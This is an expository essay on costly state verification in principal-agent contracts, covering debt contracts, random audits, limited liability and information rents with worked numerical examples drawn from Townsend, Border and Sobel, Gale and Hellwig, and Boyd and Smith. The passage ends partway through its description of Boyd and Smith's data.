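# Costly Evidence and Audits in Principal-Agent Contracts: When Honesty Must Be Paid For, and How

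## The hidden surplus, the audit and the terms of the problem

Costly state verification is a topic in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how people write agreements when they know different things. One side of the contract knows a fact that matters to both, such as the size of a profit, and the other side can learn it only through a check that costs money. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, named the topic and introduced its first model, in which a firm and an investor agree in advance which project returns will lead to a costly verification. Later work has mostly studied how to make the informed side honest and how much that costs the other side.

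Suppose a tax authority wants a share of a citizen's wealth. The citizen knows the amount, but the authority knows only how common each level of wealth is among similar citizens. If it asks, every citizen has a reason to name a low figure, and if it audits everyone, it may spend much of what it collects on auditors. An investor faces the same problem when only the entrepreneur sees a project's returns. In procurement, a government gives a monopolist enough to cover the highest possible cost of a public project and wants the unspent money back, but only the monopolist learns the actual cost.

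Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, add the examples of a manager whose subordinates hold back output and, from Kurosawa's *Seven Samurai*, brigands who demand tribute from a village. The mathematics is the same whether or not the claim to the output or tribute is just.

### The parties and their powers

The principal designs the contract and may be the authority, the investor or the government. The agent has the private information and holds a surplus x, also called the agent's type. The type space is the range of possible surpluses, from the lowest amount to the highest. Both parties are risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount of money they end up with. The surplus is fixed, so a heavy tax does not make the citizen work less or the entrepreneur choose a worse project.

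The agent first makes an advance payment y, which can be anything from zero up to x. The payment doubles as a report, since an agent who advances 60 is in effect claiming to own exactly 60. It also proves that the agent has at least 60, but not that the agent has nothing more. *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) builds its model on this asymmetry. An agent can reveal assets for free, by transferring cash or producing title documents, but has to pay someone, such as an external auditor, to establish that there are no others.

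In the basic model, an audit always reveals x exactly to the principal. The principal chooses the probability a(y) of an audit after each advance payment y, and a higher probability costs more.

Limited liability restricts what the principal can take. The agent can lose at most the advance payment y without proof of the true surplus, and at most x with proof. The whole problem depends on this cap. Without it, the principal could threaten a fine of a million times the citizen's wealth, audit one citizen in several million, and get honest reports while spending almost nothing on audits. Border and Sobel trace this argument to Gary Becker's and George Stigler's work on the economics of crime. They rule out such penalties partly because courts would not let a manager torture subordinates and the US constitution forbids the government to torture tax evaders.

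Huge rewards cause a similar problem. In an example from Border and Sobel, the agent owns 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter, and an audit costs 1. The principal can keep reducing how often it audits a report of 2 while raising the reward for an agent whom the audit finds honest. If it audits one such report in a hundred, it pays 47.5 to an audited agent who does own 2. Expected revenue after audit costs rises towards 9/8 as the audits become rarer, but no contract reaches that limit, so there is no best contract. The models therefore cap rewards too. The principal has private funds τ, so an agent who has paid y in advance can get back at most y + τ.

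The most demanding assumption is that the principal can also commit to the contract. It announces the audit probabilities and every payment before the agent moves, and then sticks to them. The principal has a strong temptation to skip the audit. If the contract works, the agent has told the truth, so the principal already knows what the audit will find. Border and Sobel also show that in an efficient scheme an honest agent never pays more after an audit than without one, and typically gets money back. An authority free to change its mind would therefore skip the audit, citizens would expect it to, and the threat of an audit would no longer keep them honest. Brigands would be even more tempted to break their commitment, because once they have ransacked a village they would rather carry off everything than return some of it as promised. Border and Sobel half-seriously propose a vindictive god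 by whom the brigands could swear.

### One round of the contract

With these pieces in place, a round runs as follows.

1. The principal announces the contract: an audit probability for each possible advance payment, and a list of refunds.
2. The agent, who knows x, advances an amount y.
3. The agent may spend effort on obtaining proof of the true surplus. The principal cannot observe this effort. An agent who obtains proof decides whether to show it.
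4. If the agent has shown proof, the principal does not audit. Otherwise the principal audits with probability a(y). A payment below the lowest possible surplus is an obvious lie, and the principal audits it for certain.
5. If there is proof that the agent held something back, the principal takes the whole surplus. If there is not, the principal keeps the advance payment and pays the refund that the contract lays down for the case at hand.

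The third step is recent. In Townsend's model and in Border and Sobel's, evidence comes only from the audit. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) presents this audit-only round in the same notation, which makes it easy to see what the agent's own evidence adds.

Having an honest agent hand over everything at the start is just an accounting convention. A tax of 30 on a citizen who owns 100 is treated as an advance payment of 100 and a refund of 70.

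### What a lie is worth

Now take an agent who holds x and considers advancing a smaller amount y. With probability a(y) an audit exposes the lie and the agent loses all of x. With probability 1 − a(y) there is no audit. The agent then loses y, gets back whatever refund r(y) the contract pays when nobody has produced proof, and keeps the hidden part x − y. Such an agent will not look for proof of their own, since it would only expose them. The expected loss is a(y)x + (1 − a(y))(y − r(y)). Subtracting this from x leaves the expected payoff from the lie:

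(1 − a(y)) × (x − y + r(y))

The formula has no term for the audited case because a detected liar keeps nothing. Taking everything is also the principal's best choice, because the penalty never falls on an honest agent. Raising it to the limit therefore costs the principal nothing and makes every lie less attractive.

Suppose the authority audits an advance payment of 60 with probability one quarter and pays no refund without proof. A citizen who owns 100 but advances only 60 keeps 40 three times in four, so this lie is worth 30 on average. If the contract also returned 4 to anyone who advanced 60 and escaped an audit, the lie would be worth 33.

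The incentive constraint requires that, for every x, the agent expects to keep at least as much by advancing the full surplus as by telling the best available lie. If the best lie for the citizen with 100 is to advance 60, and there is no refund without proof, the contract must leave that citizen at least 30. This amount is the information rent, which is what the agent must keep for truthful reporting to be worthwhile.

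The loss function λ(x) gives the smallest expected loss that type x can incur from a false report. Here λ(100) is 70, so the information rent x − λ(x) is 30, and the principal can take at most 70 on average from this citizen. A citizen who owns 80 has less to hide and would gain only 15 by advancing 60. The poorest type gets no rent, because it can understate only by advancing an amount that nobody could honestly report, and the principal always audits such amounts.

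The authority could reduce the rent by auditing payments of 60 more often, and if it always audited them, as in Townsend's contract, lying would gain nothing. But when the contract works, the only people who pay 60 are those who really own 60. The authority therefore pays to audit honest people of modest means in order to deter richer people from claiming to own only 60.

### Why it is enough to look at truthful contracts

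A contract could take almost any form, such as several rounds of questions, a menu of forms to fill in, or haggling, and nobody could search through them all for the best one. The revelation principle narrows the search to contracts that simply ask agents for their type and make the truth a best response. For any contract, and any way in which agents best respond to it, one of these contracts leads to the same outcome. Allan Gibbard formulated a first version in 1973, and Roger Myerson later gave the principle its most general form.

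*Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) sketches a short proof. Suppose that under some complicated contract a citizen who owns 80 does best by ticking box C, and one who owns 50 does best by ticking box B. A new contract asks for the citizen's wealth and treats the answer "80" as a tick in box C and the answer "50" as a tick in box B. If the citizen with 80 could gain by answering "50", they could also have gained under the old contract by ticking box B. But box C was already their best choice, so they cannot gain by lying.

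This argument assumes that everyone could have sent any message, which is false when a message has to come with money. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, gives the example of a person with $10 in their pocket, who can claim to have $20 but cannot produce it.

Restrictions of this kind can break the principle. Strausz discusses a 1986 example by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont with three types of agent and two outcomes, one of which every type prefers. The first type can claim to be the first or the second, the second type can claim to be the second or the third, and the third type can only tell the truth. The principal wants to give the worse outcome to the first type and the better outcome to the other two. The principal can do this by giving the better outcome only to agents who claim to be the third type. The second type then lies and gets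 it, while the first type cannot make that claim. A truthful contract cannot achieve the same result, because it would have to reward the claim "I am the second type", which the first type can also make.

The trouble arises because the first type can pass for the second and the second for the third, but the first cannot pass for the third. Green and Laffont show that the principle holds when there are no such gaps. Ability to pay has no gaps, since anyone who can put down 80 can also put down 50 or 30, and anyone who can put down 50 can also put down 30. Strausz's more general solution is to let the contract specify which proof an agent must present with each claim. In the example, an agent who claims to be the second type would have to send the message that only the second and third types can send.

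The surplus problem has a further complication, because the contract itself determines who can send which message. Border and Sobel attach a tax to each report, and only agents who can afford that tax can send the report. They therefore state a modified version of the principle. The standard argument works once each truthful report carries the same tax as the message it replaces, because then no agent can afford a lie that he couldn't afford before.

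Kattwinkel and Preusser reach the same result with a different argument. They start from a general contract in which the agent first names a type at no cost, the principal recommends an advance payment, and telling the truth is already a best response. They then change the contract so that the principal demands the whole claimed surplus up front and treats the payment as the report. Honest agents lose nothing, since refunds can return whatever the old contract left them. Dishonest agents have fewer options, because nobody can claim to be richer than they are. Since truth was a best response when more reports were available, it remains one.

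That is also why only understatement matters. An agent who owns 60 cannot advance 80, so the incentive constraint has to rule out only payments below the true surplus. Overstatement can be ignored even where it is possible. In Border and Sobel's version, a poorer agent can sometimes afford the tax on a richer report, but they show that ignoring these upward lies does not change which schemes are efficient. Kattwinkel and Preusser likewise find that a profit-maximising principal can confine itself to a class of contracts in which no agent would want to advance more than they own, even if they could.

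Three payments can deliver the rent to the agent. A reward for the agent's own evidence goes to an agent who proves that they hid nothing. An audit refund goes to an agent whose report an audit has confirmed. A no-evidence refund, r(y), goes to an agent about whom neither side has produced proof. An agent who has hidden part of the surplus can collect only the no-evidence refund, so the payoff from lying includes r(y) but not the other two payments.

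## Audits with certainty and the debt contract

The general equilibrium theory of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu predicts that people will trade promises that depend on every event that matters to them. Real contracts are much simpler. A closely held firm issues bonds that pay a fixed amount unless the firm goes bankrupt. Many insurance policies have a deductible, so the policyholder bears small losses alone. Townsend set out to explain both the bonds and the deductibles.

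Arrow had suggested that a contract can depend only on events that both sides can check. Roy Radner formalized this by ruling out all other contracts. Townsend instead let the parties check any outcome at a cost and asked when a good contract would have them do so. In his model, the decision to check can depend on the outcome. If the parties had to decide beforehand whether to observe every outcome at a fixed cost, they would have either full insurance or none, and the model could not explain a bond whose payment is fixed in good times and varies in bad ones.

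### Townsend's contract

In the model, the agent has an uncertain income and the other person has a certain one. The agent is risk averse, so both can gain if the other person takes on some of the risk. The agent pays for any verification. A contract lists which incomes require verification and the payment due at each income.

Once the agent knows the income, they decide whether to ask for verification. An agent who doesn't ask can pay any of the amounts the contract lists for unverified incomes, and will choose the smallest. Townsend concluded that people will follow a contract only if it meets two conditions. The agent must owe the same amount at every unverified income. At every verified income, the payment plus the cost of verification must be less than that amount, because otherwise the agent would skip verification and pay the fixed amount.

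He then proved that the best contract verifies only low incomes. One version of the proof assumes that verification has a fixed cost and that the other party is risk neutral. If a contract verifies some middling incomes but not some lower ones, the verified region can be moved to the bottom of the range with the same total probability, which leaves the expected cost of verification unchanged. Payments can then be adjusted so that each side has the same average consumption as before. The agent now gets help at the lowest incomes, where it is worth most, so their consumption varies less. A risk-averse agent prefers this, so the original contract was not the best one.

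If the agent is a firm, the contract is a bond, and the firm defaults and goes through a costly audit only when it has done badly. If the agent is buying insurance, the fixed payment is the premium, and the agent files a claim only when the loss exceeds a deductible. Townsend also worked out an example in which verification costs a fixed share of the insurance payout. When the share is zero, the parties verify every income and the agent has full insurance. As the share approaches one, the range of incomes they verify shrinks to nothing.

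Townsend's bond resembles an ordinary loan, except that when the audit cost is fixed, an agent who defaults keeps a constant, positive amount because the contract also insures them. The familiar rule that creditors take everything in bankruptcy comes from a model in which nobody needs insurance.

### The one-period loan

Gale and Hellwig (1985) studied such a model in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*. An entrepreneur has a project but too little money to fund it at the efficient scale, and borrows the rest. The return depends on the size of the investment and on luck, and only the entrepreneur sees the return for free. Both sides are risk neutral. Lenders compete, so the contract gives the lender the market return on average and leaves the entrepreneur as much as possible.

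The best contract is a standard debt contract. The borrower owes a fixed repayment, bankruptcy occurs exactly when the return falls short of it, and in bankruptcy the lender takes everything left after the cost of the audit. Attar and Campioni, in *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts*, regard the model as a reformulation of Townsend's and set out the proof in steps.

The argument also works for a principal who wants to collect as much as possible. Suppose that an audit costs k, that each report either always leads to an audit or never does, and that the agent can claim to own any amount.

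The agent must owe the same sum after any report that the principal leaves unaudited. This sum is the face value of the debt, y₀. If an agent owed 0.4 after reporting 0.5 and 0.6 after reporting 0.9, with neither report audited, an agent with 0.9 would report 0.5 and pay 0.4, and the principal would never collect the higher amount.

An agent who owns less than y₀ cannot pay it, so they cannot pass for an unaudited agent, and the contract has to audit them. Any other false report leads to an audit that exposes it, so the principal can take their whole surplus without giving them a reason to lie. In Gale and Hellwig's loan market, taking the whole surplus also benefits the borrower. If a lender left something to bankrupt borrowers, it could instead take that money and lower the face value while earning the same average return. Fewer borrowers would then go bankrupt, and less of the projects'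 returns would go to auditors.

If an agent owns y₀ or more, the contract can't charge them more than y₀, even after an audit, because they would then send an unaudited report and pay y₀ instead. Auditing them therefore brings in at most y₀ and costs k, while not auditing them brings in y₀ at no cost. Dropping the audit doesn't tempt anyone else to lie, since the newly unaudited report requires the same payment, y₀, as the existing unaudited reports. The principal should therefore audit only agents who own less than y₀, and an agent who owns x pays the smaller of x and y₀.

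The result still holds when the agent has to back each report with an advance payment and so cannot overstate what they have. Let y₀ be the lowest amount that an agent can advance without an audit. Anyone richer can also advance y₀, so the contract cannot collect more than y₀ from them. Anyone poorer faces an audit and can pay at most what they own. A debt contract with face value y₀ collects the maximum in both cases and audits only agents who have less than y₀.

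The flat repayment is a strength of the verification model, because another well-known model of lending does not produce it. In that model, the lender can see the returns but not how hard the borrower worked. Attar and Campioni, citing work by Robert Innes, explain that the best contract then takes everything after a poor result and nothing after a good one, since this gives the borrower the strongest reason to work. That model produces debt only if one also assumes that repayments never fall as returns rise, an assumption the verification model does not need.

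### How high the face value should be

The proof gives the shape of the contract but leaves y₀ open. Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A principal who sets the face value y₀ collects y₀ from the fraction 1 − y₀ of agents who can pay it, and collects on average y₀/2 from the others, each of whom costs k to audit. The expected profit is

y₀(1 − y₀) + y₀²/2 − ky₀ = y₀(1 − k) − y₀²/2

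and it is highest at y₀ = 1 − k.

Raising the face value y₀ by 0.01 brings in 0.01 more from every agent above it, a fraction 1 − y₀ of the population. It also moves about one agent in a hundred into the audited group, at a cost of k each. The increase is worthwhile as long as 1 − y₀ is larger than k. For other distributions, the gain per unit of increase is the share of agents above the face value, and the cost is k times the density of agents at it. If the best face value lies strictly inside the range, the gain and cost must be equal there.

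With an audit cost of 0.2, the best face value is 0.8. The table compares it with three others. Since the average surplus is 0.5, the last three columns add up to 0.5 in every row.

| Face value | Average payment collected | Spent on audits | Principal's profit | Average rent left to agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
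| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |

In the last row, the principal audits all agents and leaves them no rent. This recovers 0.02 more from the richest agents than a face value of 0.8 does, but the audits cost 0.04 more.

Under even the best of these contracts, the principal audits four agents out of five and spends a third of what it collects on auditors. It spends 0.2 on auditing an agent who turns out to own 0.05. The principal would like to skip audits of reports below 0.2, which never recover their cost, but if it stopped auditing reports of 0.05, every richer agent would report 0.05 and pay only that.

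As audits get more expensive, the principal audits less often and leaves more to the agents. The average rent is k²/2, so it grows from 0.02 at an audit cost of 0.2 to 0.125 at a cost of 0.5. At that higher cost, the principal also makes 0.125, and the remaining 0.25 is spent on audits. If an audit costs 1 or more, the best face value is zero and the principal collects nothing.

The same figures describe a loan if the surplus is the return on a borrower's project. The project returns 0.5 on average, but no lender will lend more than 0.32 for it, because a lender can't recover more than that after audit costs at any face value. A lender who needs to recover 0.30 could set the face value at 0.6 or 1. Borrowers keep 0.08 on average at 0.6 and nothing at 1, so competition between lenders leads to 0.6.

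Gale and Hellwig let the size of the investment vary and found that it never exceeds the level that would be best if everyone could see the returns. It is strictly below that level whenever costly bankruptcy is possible. A larger investment needs a larger loan, which raises the repayment and makes bankruptcy more likely. Because the lender must still earn the market return, the entrepreneur bears the expected cost of bankruptcy and so invests less than the efficient amount. Attar and Campioni note that Gale and Hellwig regard this as a form of credit rationing in which lenders ration the size of loans. Gale and Hellwig also give conditions under which an entrepreneur who starts with more of their own money will have a smaller project.

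### Who earns the rent

An agent who owns x keeps x − y₀ if x is above the face value y₀, and nothing otherwise. With a face value of 0.8, an agent with 0.9 keeps 0.1 and an agent with 1 keeps 0.2. The average rent of 0.02 therefore goes entirely to the richest fifth of agents, who get 0.1 each on average.

These agents earn a rent because they could have claimed to own exactly 0.8, a claim the contract does not audit. An agent with 1 could make that claim, pay 0.8 and keep 0.2. An agent with 0.7 can afford only claims below the face value, where an audit is certain and a liar loses everything. The loss function λ(x) is the smaller of the surplus x and the face value y₀.

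The debt contract rewards honesty, though a lender would not normally describe it that way, since the borrower just repays 0.8 and keeps the rest. The reward is explicit under the accounting convention of the basic model, in which an honest agent first hands over everything. An agent who owns 1 advances 1, and the principal does not audit and returns 0.2. An agent who owns 0.9 advances 0.9 and gets 0.1 back. This payment is a no-evidence refund, r(y) = y − y₀, where y is the advance payment and y₀ = 0.8 is the face value of the debt. Capping the repayment at the face value is therefore equivalent to refunding everything the agent advances above it.

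The refund has to grow one for one with the advance payment. If an agent with 1 advanced all of it and got back only 0.15, they could do better by advancing 0.9, getting 0.1 back, and keeping the hidden 0.1, for a total of 0.2. With the refund y − y₀, any advance payment between 0.8 and 1 leaves this agent with 0.2, so hiding part of the surplus gains them nothing.

This contract uses neither of the other two ways of paying rent. The principal audits only agents below the face value, who cannot profit from lying and so need no audit refund. The principal also cannot reward the agent for providing evidence, because the agent has none to provide, unlike the agent in Kattwinkel and Preusser's model.

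### What depends on ruling out random audits

Townsend knew that he had derived the debt contract by restricting audits to non-random ones. In the same paper, he showed that random audits can make one party better off without hurting the other, and he called this a major criticism of his own scheme. In his closing remarks, he described the restriction as perhaps the "most troublesome" in the model.

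His argument needs only two possible incomes. Suppose a borrower's project returns either 0.4 or 1, and the debt has a face value of 0.9. The lender audits every report of 0.4 and takes the 0.4. A borrower who has made 1 keeps 0.1 by telling the truth and would lose everything by claiming 0.4. If the lender audited only some of the low reports, the lie would leave the borrower with 0.6 whenever no audit took place. But as long as the lender audits at least five in six low reports, lying yields no more than 0.1 on average, so the borrower still has no reason to lie. The lender can therefore skip one audit in six and collect as much as before.

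The saving is possible because a borrower with 1 who reports honestly keeps some of it after repaying, and risks losing that money by lying. If the face value were 1, this borrower would keep nothing by being honest, so even a small chance of escaping an audit would make lying worthwhile.

Townsend could say little about what the best random contract looks like. He conjectured that the probability of an audit would not rise with reported income and might be zero for high reports. He also pointed out that random audits are common in practice. Government agencies vary the timing of bank audits, corporations check their divisions at random, and the US tax authority is said to choose some audits at random.

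The first step in the proof of the debt result relies on every audit being either certain or ruled out. A false report is then either useless to a liar or completely safe, so all the safe reports must require the same repayment. If audits can be random, the repayments due without an audit can differ between two reports, provided that the report with the lower repayment is more likely to be audited. The proof then no longer justifies a flat repayment or a sharp line between solvent and bankrupt borrowers. Attar and Campioni therefore call the debt result fragile.

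Boyd and Smith (1993), in *How Good Are Standard Debt Contracts?*, object that even with risk-neutral parties, the models of Townsend's successors yield standard debt only because they assume non-random audits. They add that there is no reason to expect standard debt when the parties are risk-averse, even if audits are certain. This fits Townsend's finding that a defaulting agent should keep something.

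Townsend, in *Information constrained insurance* (1988), later calculated how much harm the restriction can do. In his numerical examples, two people insure each other against changes in one person's needs, which only that person can observe. Together they have 10 units of goods. In one example, where an audit uses up half a unit, hidden information does as much harm as destroying 1.2% of the goods if the contract may use random audits, and 2.6% if audits have to be certain.

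The objection is correct in theory. Costly verification alone does not lead to debt, and an explanation of real debt contracts based on it must also explain why lenders don't write random audits into them. Townsend called his model a first step and said that it could not account for firms that have both debt and publicly held shares. Lenders may leave out random audits because the benefit is too small. Boyd and Smith estimate that firms lose very little by using plain debt, so even a modest difficulty in enforcing random audits, such as a lender's reluctance to pay for a check on a borrower it already believes, could make debt the better contract.

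## Random audits and why honest reports must be paid for

A lender can safely skip some audits when truthful borrowers keep some money after repaying, because lying would put that money at risk. Conversely, a principal who skips some audits has to leave honest agents with something.

A lie that sometimes escapes an audit is worth something on average, so honesty has to be worth at least as much. Skipping an audit therefore saves its cost but makes lying more attractive to everyone richer than the report claims, and the principal may have to pay them more to stay honest.

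A principal who could impose unlimited fines or offer unlimited rewards could avoid most of this trade-off. A numerical example of each case shows where the rent comes from.

### A fine that nobody pays

In Border and Sobel's example, half of the agents own 1, a quarter own 2 and a quarter own 3, and an audit costs 1. A principal who could see everyone's wealth for free would take all of it, an average of 1.75 per agent.

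Debt contracts do much worse. With a face value of 1, everyone pays 1 and the principal audits nobody. With a face value of 2, the principal collects 1.5 on average but spends 0.5 on auditing the agents who own 1. With a face value of 3, it collects the full 1.75 and spends 0.75 on audits. The profit is 1 in each case.

Now suppose the principal can fine liars more than they own. It demands everyone's whole wealth and audits one in a hundred of the reports of 1 and 2. An agent with 3 who reports 1 keeps 2 with probability 0.99, for an average gain of 1.98. If a detected liar loses everything and also owes a fine of 198, the fine costs the agent 1.98 on average, which cancels the gain. Smaller lies gain less, so the same fine deters them too. Nobody lies or pays the fine, and the principal makes 1.7425 after spending 0.0075 on audits. With a fine ten times as large, it could cut the audits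 to about a tenth.

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) made this argument about crime in general. If offenders care only about their average gain, the number of offences depends on the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment. Halving the probability and doubling the punishment then deters crime just as well and saves money on police and courts. Society does best by making the probability almost zero and the punishment correspondingly harsh. The case is even stronger if offenders dislike risk. Becker thought the savings might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them severely.

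He also gave reasons not to go to that extreme. Estimates for seven felonies in the United States suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, which puts the best probability of conviction well above zero. He added that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict.

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, raised a different objection. If the penalty for a small offence is already extreme, nothing discourages a larger one. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Stigler concluded that penalties and the chances of detection should both rise with the seriousness of the offence. He also counted the punishment of innocent people as a cost of enforcement, though this does not arise here as long as audits make no mistakes.

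Limited liability rules out the large fine, but Stigler's problem remains. A detected liar loses everything, however small the lie, so the penalty for a given agent can't increase with the amount hidden. The principal can make large lies riskier than small ones only by auditing low reports more often.

Becker's approach may still work under limited liability if agents dread poverty enough. Townsend pointed out that if an agent's distress grows without bound as consumption approaches zero, the principal can threaten to leave a liar with almost nothing. That threat seems to work as well as an unlimited fine, so audits can be as rare as the principal likes. Risk-neutral agents don't react this way, since losing 3 is three times as bad for them as losing 1.

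### A reward that the principal almost never pays

Suppose fines are limited to the agent's wealth, and only half of the reports of 1 are audited under the debt contract with a face value of 2. An agent with 3 still has no reason to lie. Honesty leaves this agent with 1, while reporting 1 would leave them with 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1.

An agent with 2, however, keeps nothing by being honest, but could keep 1 half of the time by reporting 1 instead of 2. The principal therefore has to leave this agent 0.5 for an honest report. These agents make up a quarter of the population, so this rent costs 0.125 on average, while the skipped audits save 0.25. Profit should rise from 1 to 1.125.

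The difficulty is how to pay the 0.5. If the principal charges agents who have 2 only 1.5, agents who have 3 will also report 2 and pay 1.5. That costs the principal another 0.125 and brings the profit back to 1. The profit is also 1 with any flat charge between 1 and 3, if the principal takes everything from those who can't afford the charge and audits just often enough to keep people honest, so random audits on their own gain nothing in this example.

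The principal needs a payment that agents with 2 can collect and agents with 3 cannot. An audit makes this possible, because an agent with 3 who reported 2 will fail it. The rare reward of 47.5 is that payment. An agent who collects it also gets back the 2, for a total of 49.5. A one-in-a-hundred chance of receiving this total is worth 0.495, almost exactly the rent that the contract has to provide.

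The principal wants these audits to be as rare as possible, since their main purpose is to deliver the payment. If it audits reports of 2 with probability ε, its profit is 9/8 − ε/8. But at ε = 0, no audit triggers the payment, so the contract fails.

Huge rewards are far less effective than huge fines, which brought the profit close to 1.75. Nobody has to pay a fine that successfully deters lying, but honest agents must receive rewards that match, on average, what they could gain by lying. Making the reward larger and rarer lowers the cost of delivering this rent but does not remove the rent.

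Border and Sobel reject unlimited rewards because their approach relies on agents believing the principal's promises. A large enough promised payment becomes hard to believe, and the principal cannot pay more than it has. They therefore assume that the principal never makes a net payment to the agent, so an honest agent can get back at most the amount it advanced. They call this exact limit "somewhat arbitrary" and say that another finite limit would give the same qualitative results.

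### The best contract when rewards have a limit

Under this limit, Border and Sobel find that the best contract in their example audits reports of 1 with probability 0.6 and reports of 2 with probability 0.2. An agent who pays 2 up front and passes an audit gets all of it back. An agent who reports 3 pays 2.2 and never faces an audit.

- An agent with 1 pays 1 and keeps nothing. Any higher report requires a payment that this agent cannot afford.
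- An agent with 2 who tells the truth gets 2 back with probability 0.2 and otherwise keeps nothing, for an average of 0.4. Reporting 1 would leave them with 1 with probability 0.4, which is also worth 0.4.
- An agent with 3 who tells the truth keeps 0.8. Reporting 2 would leave them with 1 with probability 0.8, and reporting 1 would leave them with 2 with probability 0.4. Both lies are worth 0.8.

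Any lie an agent can afford leaves it exactly as well off as telling the truth, so no agent gains by lying and the principal pays no more for honesty than it has to. The principal collects 1, 1.6 and 2.2 on average from the three types, or 1.45 overall. The audits cost 0.35, leaving a profit of 1.10.

The principal audits reports of 2 with probability 0.2 because the refund can be at most 2, and no lower probability would give these agents an average refund of 0.4.

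A principal with private funds τ can refund up to 2 + τ and so needs fewer of these audits. Border and Sobel's paper does not cover that case, but their method extends to it. Write a₁ and a₂ for the audit probabilities after reports of 1 and 2. The refund must be worth as much to an agent with 2 as reporting 1, so (2 + τ)a₂ = 1 − a₁. At the best contract an agent with 3 finds the two lies equally attractive, so 2(1 − a₁) = 1 − a₂. Solving the two equations gives a₂ = 1/(5 + 2τ), and the profit is

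9/8 − 1/(8(5 + 2τ))

This is 1.10 with no private funds and 1.12 with private funds of 10. The table compares these contracts with the three debt contracts. The last three columns add up to the average wealth of 1.75 in every row.

| Contract | Audit probability, report of 1 | Audit probability, report of 2 | Spent on audits | Average rent | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, face value 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
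| Debt, face value 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Debt, face value 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Random audits, no private funds | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Random audits, private funds of 10 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 1.12 |
| Limit with unlimited rewards (out of reach) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.125 |

More private funds help the principal and raise the agents' rents, because the principal uses the money to replace audits with payments. Not every agent gains from random audits. Compared with a debt of 2, the random contract without private funds leaves agents with 2 better off by 0.4 and agents with 3 worse off by 0.2.

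Under that contract, auditors and agents together still end up with more than a third of the wealth. The principal audits 35% of the population (30% who own 1 and 5% who own 2) and never catches anyone lying, because they all report honestly.

### How often each report needs an audit

The probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 follow from a general rule. Suppose the principal wants to collect λ(x) on average from an honest agent with x. When there is no refund without proof, advancing a smaller amount y costs that agent a(y)x + (1 − a(y))y on average. This has to be at least λ(x), which requires

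a(y) ≥ (λ(x) − y) / (x − y)

for every x above y. In the example, λ is 1, 1.6 and 2.2. To stop an agent with 2 from reporting 1, the audit probability has to be at least 0.6/1. To stop an agent with 3 from doing so, it has to be at least 1.2/2, which is also 0.6. For reports of 2, only the agent with 3 matters, and the lowest possible probability is 0.2/1.

Kattwinkel and Preusser show that an efficient contract uses the lowest audit probability that satisfies this condition for every richer agent, unless the limit on refunds requires a higher one. They call a contract efficient if the principal cannot collect more from any type, or audit any type less, without collecting less from some type or auditing some type more.

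The fraction in the rule equals one only if λ(x) = x, so the principal needs to audit a report with certainty only when she wants to take everything from some richer agent. If every richer agent keeps a rent, a random audit is enough. In a debt contract, an agent who owns exactly the face value pays all of it, so the principal has to audit every lower report with certainty to keep this agent honest. Kattwinkel and Preusser show that when the surplus can take any value in a range, an efficient contract avoids random audits only if it collects the same amounts as a debt contract.

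Border and Sobel had already proved that in an efficient contract the audit probability falls as reported wealth rises, as Townsend had conjectured. The principal may audit a group of low reports with certainty, always leaves at least one high report unaudited, and audits the reports in between at random. Richer agents pay more on average and keep more. These properties hold for any distribution of wealth. The distribution affects only which efficient contract the principal prefers.

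Border and Sobel explain that a tax authority audits mostly people who report low wealth because understating wealth is the only lie worth telling. The authority can also apply the rule separately to each group of similar taxpayers, such as those with the same occupation or neighbourhood. A surgeon who reports a clerk's income would then face a likely audit, even though a clerk who reports the same income would not.

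The best contract is hard to compute because an agent's best lie may be far from the truth. In many related problems, such as auction design, it's enough to stop each type from imitating the next one down. Here the agent with 3 is just as tempted to claim 1 as to claim 2. If the principal designed the contract to deter only the smaller lie, it could audit reports of 1 too rarely, and its richest agents would then claim 1.

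Random audits with rewards for honesty are also best in settings beyond this example. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, studied a principal who wants to redistribute income among taxpayers. They found that in very general circumstances the principal should audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers whose reports prove true.

### What lenders lose by using debt

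In the three-wealth example, random audits raise the principal's profit by a tenth. But an audit in that example costs as much as the poorest agents own, and half of the agents are that poor. Corporate lending is very different, since few firms fail in any one year and the direct costs of bankruptcy are a small share of a firm's assets. Boyd and Smith tried to measure how much firms in that market lose by using standard debt.

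Boyd and Smith turned Border and Sobel's model into a model of a loan. A firm needs one unit of money for a project. It puts in some of its own and borrows the rest from lenders, who must earn the risk-free interest rate on average. The lenders have no other money when the project ends, so an audited firm always pays at least the cost of the audit. Boyd and Smith computed the best contract with random audits and the best one with non-random audits, which is standard debt. The loss from using debt is the difference between what the firm expects to keep under the two contracts.

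The figures are based on data from 1972 to 1991 for ten US industries, picked at random from Compustat, a database of company accounts. Owners' equity financed between 31% and 58% of assets, depending on the industry. The real risk-free interest rate was 1.68% a year. The returns in each industry were grouped into ten levels.

Compustat deletes firms that have failed, so the data contained no bankruptcies. Boyd and Smith added two equally likely bankruptcy levels below the lowest return in each industry, with a combined probability of 0.677%, the average yearly failure rate of nonfinancial firms. Earlier studies had put the direct costs of bankruptcy at 1% to 6% of assets, and Boyd and Smith chose 3.5% as their best guess. They also ran a version meant to favour random audits as much as the evidence allowed, with a cost of 10% and three times the failure rate.

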